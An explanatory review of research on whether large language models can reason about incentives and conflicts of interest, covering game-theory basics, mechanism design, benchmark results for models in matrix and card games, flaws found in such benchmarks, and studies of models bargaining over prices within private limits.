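# Can large language models reason about incentives and conflicts of interest in social and political settings?

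## What does it take to reason about incentives and conflicts of interest?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. People often ask LLMs about other people's interests, such as what a landlord would accept, why a coalition partner is stalling, or whether a government means its threat. To answer well, an LLM must work out what each party wants, what each will do given what it expects of the others, and what agreement or rule would settle the matter.

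In everyday use, "conflict of interest" means that an official has a private stake in a public decision. Game theorists, who study mathematically how people's choices interact, use the phrase more broadly for any situation in which the parties prefer different outcomes. The official's situation is one example, because the decision that is best for the official may not be best for the public.

People already use models for problems that involve incentives and conflicts of interest. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) notes the growing use of LLMs in negotiation and competitive games. Models now buy and sell on people's behalf, advise people who are about to negotiate, and forecast political events. A shopping program that misjudges what a seller would accept can overpay with its owner's money. An adviser that treats a shared problem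 as a contest can talk a client out of a deal that both sides would have preferred.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An LLM agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools or sending messages to others. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that composes the model's instructions, runs its tools and keeps its records. In a long negotiation, the harness determines whether the model's input still includes last week's offers, so when an agent bargains badly, the cause may be the model or the harness.

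### Two towns and a clean-up

Suppose two towns share a polluted lake. Each can pay 3 for a clean-up that is worth 2 to each town. If both pay, each gets 2 from its own clean-up and 2 from its neighbour's, minus the 3 it spent, which leaves 1. If only one pays, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and its neighbour gets 2 without paying. If neither pays, both get 0. In the table, Town A's result comes first.

| | Town B pays | Town B does not pay |
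|---|---|---|
| Town A pays | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Town A does not pay | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This situation is a game, meaning that each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is for each party. A party's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Town B pays, Town A gets 1 by paying and 2 by refusing. If Town B refuses, Town A gets −1 by paying and 0 by refusing. Refusing is therefore Town A's best response whatever Town B does, and the same holds for Town B.

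An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every party's choice is a best response to the others'. The only equilibrium here is for neither town to pay. In every other cell of the table, at least one town could raise its own payoff by refusing to pay. Yet both towns would be better off if both paid than if neither did.

Talking alone does not help. Even if Town A believes Town B's promise to pay, Town A still earns 2 by refusing and only 1 by paying. Having one town move first does not help either. Once Town A has paid, Town B earns 1 by paying and 2 by refusing, so it refuses. Town A can foresee this and keeps its money. Game theorists call reasoning from the last move back to the first backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* applies the same analysis to the best-known game of this kind, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two arrested robbers each do better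 by confessing whatever the other does, though both would serve less time if both stayed silent. A game is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of its four payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls them, from highest to lowest, temptation for the lone defector (2 for the towns), reward for joint cooperation (1), punishment for joint defection (0) and the sucker's payoff for the lone cooperator (−1).

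The prisoner's dilemma is the two-party case of a social dilemma, which is a kind of mixed-motive game (a term explained below). The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the standard two-part definition in *Social Dilemmas* (1980). Each individual gets a higher payoff for defecting, or not cooperating, no matter what the others do, but everyone gets a lower payoff if all defect than if all cooperate. The definition compares each party's payoffs only with that party's other payoffs, so we can recognize a city's traffic dilemma without deciding whether a driver's convenience outweighs a cyclist's health.

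### Shared and opposed interests

In a zero-sum game, one party's gain is exactly the other's loss. Splitting a fixed grant from a regional government would be zero-sum for the two towns, because every extra unit for one would come out of the other's share. The clean-up is not zero-sum, because the towns' combined payoff is 2 when both pay, 1 when one pays and 0 when neither does. It is a mixed-motive game, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

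The term "mixed-motive game" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) offers a geometric test. Each outcome is a point on a graph, with one party's payoff on each axis. The points all lie on a downward-sloping line in a game of pure conflict, and on an upward-sloping line in a game of pure common interest. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of points joined by a line that slopes down and at least one pair joined by a line that slopes up. For the towns, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) helps both, while moving from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) helps one at the other's expense.

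Schelling places wars, strikes and negotiations in the mixed class. A conflict stops being pure as soon as one side can threaten damage or offer compensation, because there are then outcomes that both sides want to avoid or both would welcome, and they have something to bargain over. For example, if one of the towns could hold up the whole grant in court, dividing it would no longer be zero-sum.

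### Private information and rules

So far each town knows everything in the table. Real parties usually have private information, which is information that matters to the outcome and that only one party has. They also act under rules that somebody chose. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the parties' statements or choices into an outcome.

For example, suppose a regional council fines a town 2 if it does not pay for a clean-up. A town that refuses now gets 0 if its neighbour pays and −2 if its neighbour refuses, while a town that pays gets 1 and −1 in the same two cases. Paying is therefore the best response in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 1. But somebody has to inspect the lake and collect the fines. Each town gains only 1 from full cooperation, so if enforcement costs each town more than 1, the towns end up worse off than they were with the pollution. Dawes raises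 this objection to rewards and coercion in general, and adds that coercive systems seem to give people a motive to get around the rules.

The design is harder when only the towns know how much they would benefit. Suppose the council instead organises a single clean-up at a cost of 3, asks each town how much it would benefit, goes ahead if the reported benefits cover the cost, and divides the bill in proportion to the reports. Each town would actually benefit by 2. If both report 2, each pays 1.5 and nets 0.5. If Town A reports 1 and Town B reports 2, Town A pays 1 and nets 1, while Town B pays 2 and nets nothing. If both report 1, the reports add up to only 2, so the council cancels the project and the towns lose a clean-up worth 4 that would have cost 3. Mechanism design is the theory of how to choose such rules. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) describes the same pattern in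 its account of the theory, where beneficiaries of joint projects understate their benefits to reduce their contributions, and worthwhile projects fail. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if no party gains by misreporting what it wants or knows, so the council's rule is not incentive-compatible.

### Five abilities

Studies of language models often group the abilities needed to reason about incentives and conflicts of interest under one heading, such as "strategic reasoning" or "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and use them to predict behaviour). Pechon-Elkins and Chun object that an aggregate score conflates distinct abilities. At least five are worth distinguishing.

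Solving a game whose payoffs are stated is the narrowest of these abilities. Given the towns' table, a model has to compare four pairs of numbers. Larger games require longer calculations, but the model is still given all the information it needs. The problem with testing this ability on famous games is that their solutions are widely published. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that most evaluations rely on standard games that are common in the text models learn from, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from memory.

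When playing a game against others, a player also has to work out what the others are actually like. Suppose the towns face their choice every year for three years, and Town B pays in the first year and afterwards copies whatever Town A did the year before. Town A earns 2, then 0, then 0 if it always refuses. It earns 3 in total if it always pays, and 4 if it pays twice and refuses in the final year. The table doesn't show how Town B will behave, so Town A has to learn this from what Town B does. Zhang and Sarkar therefore separate computing a best response from judging how many steps ahead an opponent is thinking. A player can also predict a move correctly but fail to use the prediction. In an illustration that van Duijn and colleagues take from Riemer and colleagues, a player correctly says that the opponent always plays rock, and then plays scissors.

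Payoffs are a poor measure of either skill. A town that refuses to pay earns 2 if its neighbour is generous and 0 if its neighbour is selfish, though its reasoning is the same in both cases. *CHBench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning, constructs a game in which the stronger strategic reasoner has a much lower expected payoff than the other player.

Most real situations are described in words, without a payoff table. To recognise the game, a model has to work out who the parties are, what each can do, and how each ranks the outcomes. Similar stories can describe different games. Dawes compares Garrett Hardin's herdsmen with Adam Smith's butcher and baker. All of them seek their own profit, but the herdsmen ruin a common pasture, while the butcher and baker leave their customers better off. On Dawes's figures, a pasture supports ten bulls at 1,000 pounds each or eleven at 900, so the herdsman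 who adds the eleventh goes from 1,000 pounds of cattle to 1,800 while the total falls by 100. In the clean-up story, changing a single number could also change the game. If a town's own clean-up were worth 4 to it instead of 2, paying would be its best response whatever the neighbour did, and there would be no dilemma, though a newspaper report of the dispute might read almost identically. A model that has learned to answer "tragedy of the commons" whenever a story involves a lake would get this case wrong.

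People can also act the same way for different reasons, which they often don't state. Town B may refuse because it is short of money, because it gets little from a clean lake, because it expects Town A to refuse, or because its mayor has promised not to raise taxes before an election. Each reason calls for a different response. A loan would help if Town B is short of money, but not if it expects Town A to refuse, in which case a binding commitment from Town A might help. If the reason is the mayor's promise, the mayor's interest differs from the town's, so it is a mistake to treat Town B as one party with one payoff. Game theory gives little help in identifying these motives, since its calculations start from payoffs that somebody has already assigned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that the assignment rest on sound empirical evidence.

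Designing rules that change the incentives draws on all the other abilities at once. The designer has to foresee how each party will respond to a rule that does not exist yet, including how it might lie or evade. Sometimes no perfect rule exists, and a model has to recognize this. The Nobel Prize account gives the example of a piano's seller and buyer, each of whom knows only their own valuation. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, if participation is voluntary, no mechanism can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the piano more. When both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best achievable rule produces a sale only if the buyer's valuation is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's.

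### What a model can work out and what it tends to do

Suppose a model playing Town A pays for the clean-up and loses 1 because Town B does not pay. The model may have misread the table, or it may have read the table perfectly and paid anyway. Researchers call the first a matter of capability and the second a matter of disposition, or propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. Most evaluation has concerned capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes the slower progress on evaluating propensities to the lack of a proper formal model for them. Researchers have mostly measured propensities by averaging some bias or tendency.

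People also cooperate at a loss, and usually nobody concludes that they have miscalculated. Dawes gives the examples of voting, donating to public television and declining to rob a bank even when certain of getting away with it. In such cases people also value things that the external payoffs leave out, such as concern for others, social norms and conscience. In the example of the two towns, paying lowers Town A's own payoff by 1 and raises Town B's by 2. If Town A values each unit of Town B's payoff at *w* units of its own, paying is worth 2*w* − 1 to it, which is positive when *w* exceeds one half. If Town A cares more than half as much about Town B as about itself, it should therefore always pay, and it no longer faces a dilemma.

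A language model may have such a concern because of its training, or it may be imitating the way considerate people write or following an instruction to be fair. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake a refusal to pay for shrewd play. The model may only be repeating the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which case it would also refuse in the version where a town's own clean-up is worth 4 to it.

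A single choice therefore does little to distinguish a model's understanding of the incentives from its disposition, so experimenters need further tests. They can ask the model what each choice would earn and what a purely self-interested town would do, before asking what it chooses. They can tell it to maximise only its own payoff and see whether its choice changes. They can also alter the numbers so that a player who understands them would switch. If a model correctly identifies the self-interested choice and makes it when told to, but pays when not given that instruction, its cooperation is a disposition. If it still pays when told to maximise its own payoff, it may have misunderstood the game, or its disposition may be strong enough to override the instruction. Experimenters can then examine its written reasoning.

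## Can models find the best move when the rules and payoffs are written down?

Early language models often missed the best move even in games with two players and two options each, but the best models of 2026 rarely miss it even in card games with several pages of rules. Some published results, both favorable and unfavorable to the models, came from errors in the tests, so the tests need checking too.

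### The first models

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one game, the ring-network game, each player has two options, and one of the opponent's options gives the opponent a higher payoff whatever the player does. The player can therefore work out what the opponent will choose and pick the best response. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the best action in four versions of the game, 20 times each. It chose correctly in 10% of trials in one version and in none in the other three.

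Guessing would have been right half the time, so something drew GPT-4 to the wrong option. In two of the versions, the wrong option had a higher average payoff across the opponent's two choices, so a player who ignored the opponent's incentives would prefer it. When the researchers told GPT-4 what the opponent would do, it found the best response every time. When it had to predict the opponent's choice first, it predicted correctly in at least 95% of trials but then chose its own move correctly in only 60% to 75%. Other researchers have also found this gap between belief and action.

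*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. The researchers left out the games' names, labelled the options A and B, and varied the order of the options, the payoffs attached to each label and the players' stated preferences. When GPT-4o had to answer the stag hunt without writing out its reasoning, it picked whichever option came second about three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy was 34 percentage points lower in both games when the correct answer went against its habits. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell by between 16 and 32 points.

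GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o also tended to choose the option that could lead to the largest joint payoff. Earlier researchers had taken such choices as a sign that the models were cooperative. Herr and colleagues instead attribute them to a bias toward the largest numbers in the prompt, which would make them a failure of capability. The workshop version of their study is titled *Large Language Models Are Bad Game Theoretic Reasoners* (2024).

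Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 play 1,224 ten-round games. GPT-4 did best, with 87% of the highest achievable score in the prisoner's dilemma family of games. It did badly in the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. In this version, each player gets 10 points if they go together to the event that player prefers, 7 if they go together to the other one, and 0 if they go alone.

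People often solve this game by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two events. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. It matched the program half the time and earned 50 points, but alternating too would have earned it 85. When the researchers had GPT-4 predict the other player's choice before making its own, it began alternating in the fifth round.

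GPT-4's good results in the prisoner's dilemma are weaker evidence of reasoning than they look. It cooperated until the other player defected once, then defected for the rest of the game. Both players knew that the game had ten rounds. Defecting against a cooperating partner in the last round would have earned 10 instead of 8, and the partner would have had no chance to retaliate. GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round, so backward induction probably contributed little to its score.

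### Measuring depth of reasoning

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models, including some of the first reasoning models, and estimated how many steps ahead each one reasons. In their method, an imaginary level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to players at levels 0 and 1, and so on. A player at level *k* picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(*γkU*), where *U* is the option's expected payoff and *γ* adjusts for the game's context, so players at higher levels choose the better option more reliably. The researchers had each model play each of 13 games 30 times and estimated the average level that best fitted its choices.

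An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), gives the scores for each game. Counting ties, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest in seven games, DeepSeek-R1 in five and OpenAI's o1 in four. No model was strong in every game. In the basic competitive game, o1 scored 4.74 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08, while in the basic mixed-motive game, o1 scored 0.14 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.72. Asking a model to write out its steps helped in some games and hurt in others. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game but fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in a cooperative one.

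The identity assigned to a model also affected how well some models reasoned, even though it didn't change the payoffs. According to the published version, GPT-4o reasoned better when the researchers assigned it a female identity, and Gemini 2.0 reasoned worse when they gave it a minority sexual orientation.

A model can reason deeply and still get a low score. In a prisoner's dilemma, players at every level above 0 tend to defect, so a model that fully understands the game but cooperates out of concern for the other player scores near 0, as if it had chosen at random. This may explain o1's low score in the mixed-motive game, since its scores elsewhere were among the highest.

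### New games on demand

The games in these studies were small, and many were famous. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a program that generates new two-player, zero-sum betting games with hidden cards. The program first randomly picks a sequence of phases, such as betting, auctions, simultaneous moves and chances to look at a card. It then picks the deck, hand sizes, betting order, special roles and scoring rules. Each component comes with its own text, and the program joins these texts into a rulebook of 8,600 to 39,000 characters.

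In one of the games, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, puts 3 of their 10 chips into the pot, and can bet again in up to two rounds. Between the rounds, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, but has a 50% chance of having to pay a chip for it. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

Many random combinations of rules make poor games, so the program discards a game if, for example, players choosing moves at random need more than ten moves each on average or one seat wins more than 65% of decided deals. It kept 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and the researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible. They then measured each game on five axes, using simulations with simple automatic players and no language models.

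| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many distinct situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between moves depends on what happens later in the deal |
| Opponent dependence | How much the comparison between moves depends on who the opponent is |
| Private information | How much a player gains by planning around its own cards |
| Precision | How much a small departure from the best move costs |

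Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Nine of them played in April and May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September. Paired models played each deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither gained from having the better seat. Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches.

GPT-6 Astra came first, rated 0.72 chips per game above the average of the twelve models. GPT-5.4 (+0.64), Gemini 3.8 Flash (+0.63) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (+0.63) followed, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 (both +0.45). Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came last at −2.56. The order at the top is uncertain, because the September models played fewer opponents and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 0.52 to 0.94. The gap between the best and worst model grew from 3.3 chips on all 50 games to 5.6 on the eight hardest,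 partly because those games had larger stakes. With stakes put on the same scale, the gap on the eight hardest games was still 1.35 times the gap on all 50.

### Play against an equilibrium opponent

Shadarevian and colleagues tested models against equilibrium strategies, because a tournament only shows how models compare with each other. They computed equilibria for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play 1,080 matches against them. In a two-player zero-sum game, nobody can beat an equilibrium strategy on average over both seats, so the best possible result is to break even. Five frontier models, the most capable of those tested, broke even, with an average result of −0.004 chips per deal (95% confidence interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

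The researchers also scored 66,306 decisions from the tournament, on 24 of the solved games. They measured each decision's regret, which is the number of chips it gives up compared with the best move if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions, and in at least 98.6% even on the hardest third of the games. On those games, most of the other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95%, and the weakest group fell to 69%. However, the researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third, because most of the others were too large to solve.

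Zero regret is not the same as equilibrium play, as the much simpler game of matching pennies shows. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Player A wins 1 from Player B if the coins match and loses 1 to Player B if they differ.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| A shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would do better by turning the coin over. Suppose A shows heads with probability *p*. B then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average by showing tails, and 1 − 2*p* by showing heads. Unless *p* is one half, one of these is positive and B can profit. The same reasoning applies to B's choice, so in the only equilibrium both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

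A player who always shows heads loses 1 in every round to an opponent who has noticed. Against an equilibrium opponent, who chooses at random, the same player earns 0 on average. Any other way of playing would earn the same, so the player has zero regret. Matches against an equilibrium opponent therefore cannot reveal this weakness.

Shadarevian and colleagues tested separately whether models randomize when they should. They looked for points in the solved games where every optimal strategy involves chance, and gave each model the same prompt ten times. Models typically did not vary their answers as the equilibrium requires, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points. Assuming that a model plays all its other moves at equilibrium, the researchers estimate that an opponent who knew its tendencies at these points could win only about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra,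 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. In a game like matching pennies, where everything depends on being unpredictable, an opponent who knew a model's tendencies would win every round.

### Reasoning about the opponent

An equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent, but another strategy may win more against a particular opponent. One of the generated games uses only a jack, a queen and a king, and everyone knows who holds the queen. In equilibrium, a player with the jack bluffs with probability 9/13. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, but lost six chips on each bluff because Llama called every time. GPT-5.4 also worked out the equilibrium, but folded when it held the queen and the opponent bet, which was right because the other models almost never bluffed. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall, but its rating in this game was −0.95.

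Models can use information about an opponent's strategy when they are given it. The researchers had three models write programs to play 20 of the games, then had models play against those programs with and without a description of the program's strategy. Models gained an average of 0.72 more chips per game when they had the description. For five games in which the researchers could compute the best response to each program, they scored play from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. With the description, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to 1.01, where values just above 1 reflect chance. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 both with and without the description, so it made no use of it on these games. None of the three September models took part in this experiment.

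Reasoning about the opponent unaided did not seem to help the models. The researchers used another language model to grade the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves, giving 0 to 3 points for each of three kinds: reasoning about one's own cards, planning ahead, and reasoning about the opponent. In games where private information mattered most, each extra point for reasoning about one's own cards went with 1.15 more chips than it did in other games. For planning ahead, the corresponding difference was 0.93 chips in the games with the most temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent had no such link to winnings. These are correlations, and the format may explain the lack of a link for opponent reasoning, because a model that plays an unknown opponent for a single deal has almost nothing to learn from.

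### Errors in the tests

Models are trained on a great deal of text about poker, so Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether memorised text could explain the ranking of models in these card games. If it did, the ranking should show up most clearly in the games closest to poker. They measured each game's distance from Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two small versions that researchers often study, and found that distance made no difference once they allowed for the five axes. The ranking also held on ten newly generated games outside the original 50, where predictions made before play had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results (1 would be perfect agreement). General knowledge of betting may still have helped on the new games, but the researchers count such knowledge as part of what they want to measure. Tests that use famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma have no comparable protection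 against memorised answers.

Errors can also arise in recording the models' answers, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun discovered in their own benchmark, for which seven models played 1,855 games in February 2026. In their first version, they credited Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with "strategic defection timing" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They had limited each response to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Kimi K2 often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The parser, the code that reads the answers, then recorded a default move without warning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the default was to defect, and it made up 78% of Kimi K2's moves. In an auction, the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that had not answered appeared to bid perfectly.

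The defaults also distorted the other models' results. In the recorded data, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 76%, but among genuine answers it stayed between 89% and 95% through all 15 rounds. In a bluffing game, some models earned inflated ratings by beating opponents whose moves the parser had filled in.

The bluffing game, Strategic Claim, also had the wrong equilibrium target. Each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims to hold that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points. A player who challenges the other's claim gains 4 if it was a bluff and loses 2 if it was honest. If a claim is a bluff with probability *q*, a challenge earns 4*q* − 2(1 − *q*) on average, which is zero when *q* is one third.

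In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed for the corrected version, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal chances, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal chances, and everyone else is honest. A player falsely claims 6 with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 and honestly claims 6 with probability 1/6, so one third of claims of 6 are bluffs and challenging them gains nothing on average. Players bluff with two of the six numbers, so they bluff 1/3 of the time overall and 2/3 of the time when they have one of the three lowest numbers.

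The first version measured bluffing among the three lowest numbers but compared it with a target of 0.340, which came from payoffs the game did not use. The models seemed to approach this target, reaching 0.344 in the last rounds. The agreement was largely an accident, because the parser's default move was never a bluff, which lowered the average. Among genuine answers, the bluff rate was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the round.

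Individual models differed much more, from 0.11 to 0.73. Assuming that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium-based formulas that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. Some of those formulas resemble the one that Jia and colleagues used to estimate depth of reasoning. Such a formula can produce a precise-looking score even for a model that is following a simple habit.

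*GENSTRAT* holds up better under the same scrutiny. Its parser had to replace at most 0.33% of any model's moves with random ones. The researchers found faults in 34 of the 50 rulebooks, mostly missing details, but correcting them made little difference. When the researchers reran 542 matches with corrected rules, the models made the same decisions 84% to 94% of the time, compared with 88% to 97% when given an identical prompt twice.

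Larger changes of wording can matter much more. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) varied the story around a game separately from its structure. GPT-3.5 was very sensitive to the story and weak at abstract strategy, while GPT-4 responded more to the game's structure. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described Strategic Claim in three ways that were meant to be equivalent. When it held one of the three lowest numbers, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original description, 67% with a formal one and 65% with a minimal one. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58–59% of the time with all three. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the range of allowed claims more prominently, so it is unclear which difference affected GPT-4o-mini. A bluff rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another. Neither study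 included a GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 model.

### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, no agreement can make both players better off, and an equilibrium strategy protects a player whatever the opponent does. In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, going to football together and going to ballet together are both equilibria. A player who has found both still has to guess which one the other player expects, and if each goes to the event they prefer, both get nothing. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect decisions in card games therefore do not show that newer models have overcome GPT-4's failure to take turns. None of the studies above repeated that experiment with a GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 model. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees protection, because two players can combine against a third. In single deals without memory,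 no player can build trust, retaliate or keep a promise.

Shadarevian and colleagues also tested the models on two games in which the players' interests partly agree, a market and a contract negotiation. The models finished in roughly the same order as in the card games, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.82. But these rankings are based on the difference between the two players' payoffs, so a model can rate highly by leaving its partner with little, and a deal that benefits both sides equally raises neither one's rating.

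## Can a model bargain with one other party?

When the leading models of 2026 haggle over a price, they do not often make the most costly mistakes, such as paying more than the client's maximum or missing a deal that would have suited both sides. They differ widely in how good a price they get, and there is little evidence that they get good prices by working out what the other party wants.

### Hidden limits

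Suppose the owner of a bicycle will sell it for 60 or more, and a buyer will pay up to 100. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal, and the total gain is 100 − 60 = 40. At a price of 85, the seller gains 25 and the buyer gains 15. A party's surplus share is its fraction of the total gain, so the seller's share is 62.5% and the buyer's is 37.5%.

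Each party knows only its own limit, so neither knows whether a deal is possible. If the limits were reversed, with the seller needing 100 and the buyer able to pay only 60, the right result would be no deal, because any price would leave at least one of them worse off and the two together 40 worse off.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which the piano sale illustrated earlier, shows that no bargaining rule can secure every good deal, even between perfect reasoners. The theorem assumes that taking part is voluntary, that neither party can be sure a deal is possible, that the rule must make honesty each party's best response, and that no outsider adds money.

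For example, suppose the buyer's limit is either 65 or 100 and the seller's is either 60 or 95, with all four combinations equally likely. A deal is possible in three of them, with gains of 40, 5 and 5, so the average gain over all four is 12.5. Under a rule that closes every possible deal, a buyer with a limit of 100 could claim a limit of 65. That buyer would still get the bicycle half the time, when the seller's limit was 60, and would pay at most 65. The lie would earn at least 35 half the time, or 17.5 on average, so the rule must give that buyer at least as much for being honest. By the same reasoning, a seller with a limit of 60 must get at least 17.5 for not claiming 95. Each party has the more favourable limit half the time, so the rule must give them at least 8.75 + 8.75 = 17.5 in total on average. The deals create only 12.5, so some possible deals must fail unless an outsider adds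 the missing 5.

The theorem also covers haggling, because for any equilibrium of a haggling process there is a rule under which honest reports lead to the same results. A failed deal therefore does not prove bad reasoning, since each side may have been right to hold out given what it knew.

### Do models keep to their own limits?

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. All five date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 Craigslist and Amazon listings. In 200 of them, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum.

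The models made offers through fixed commands and sent messages separately, so a price mentioned in conversation did not count as an offer. The seller posted an opening price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to bargain. The instructions told each model never to make a deal beyond its limit and to check its gain before accepting. They also suggested tactics such as an aggressive opening offer.

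With those reminders, the models rarely broke their limits. When a deal was possible, each did so in under 1% of negotiations. When no deal was possible, buyers did so in at most 0.4%, and sellers in 0% (o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1). Some sellers broke their limits much more often against a strong opponent. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of the listings where no deal was possible, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%.

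Weaker models also struggled when bargaining required harder calculations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew how strong consumer demand was, and the two parties had to agree on both a quantity and a payment. The providers' basic models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the flagships.

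In simple price bargaining, the problem had nearly disappeared by the spring of 2026. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations, including 600 in which no deal could have suited both sides. In those 600, twelve of the models never agreed to a deal, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to one. These are the newest models in any of the bargaining studies described here. None of the studies included a GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 model.

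### Who gets the better price?

Bergemann and colleagues found much larger differences in how the models divided the gain. The table covers the 400 listings where a deal was possible and averages over all five opponents.

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98% | 77.0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 97% | 72.6% | 92% |
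| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94% | 49.6% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94% | 57.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86% | 57.6% | 95% |

o3 took the largest share in both roles and also closed the most deals, even though hard bargaining might be expected to lose deals. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its limit on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of the remaining distance to its limit in each round, more than any other seller. A seller with a limit of 60 that followed these averages would ask for 182, then 115, then 85. Because it started high, o3 could make large concessions and still end well above its limit.

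Bergemann and colleagues attribute this approach's success to price discrimination, or charging each buyer as much as that buyer will pay. Because the seller starts high and lowers the price, buyers who accept early pay more than those who hold out. o3 took 88.4% of the gain when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% when it sold to another copy of itself.

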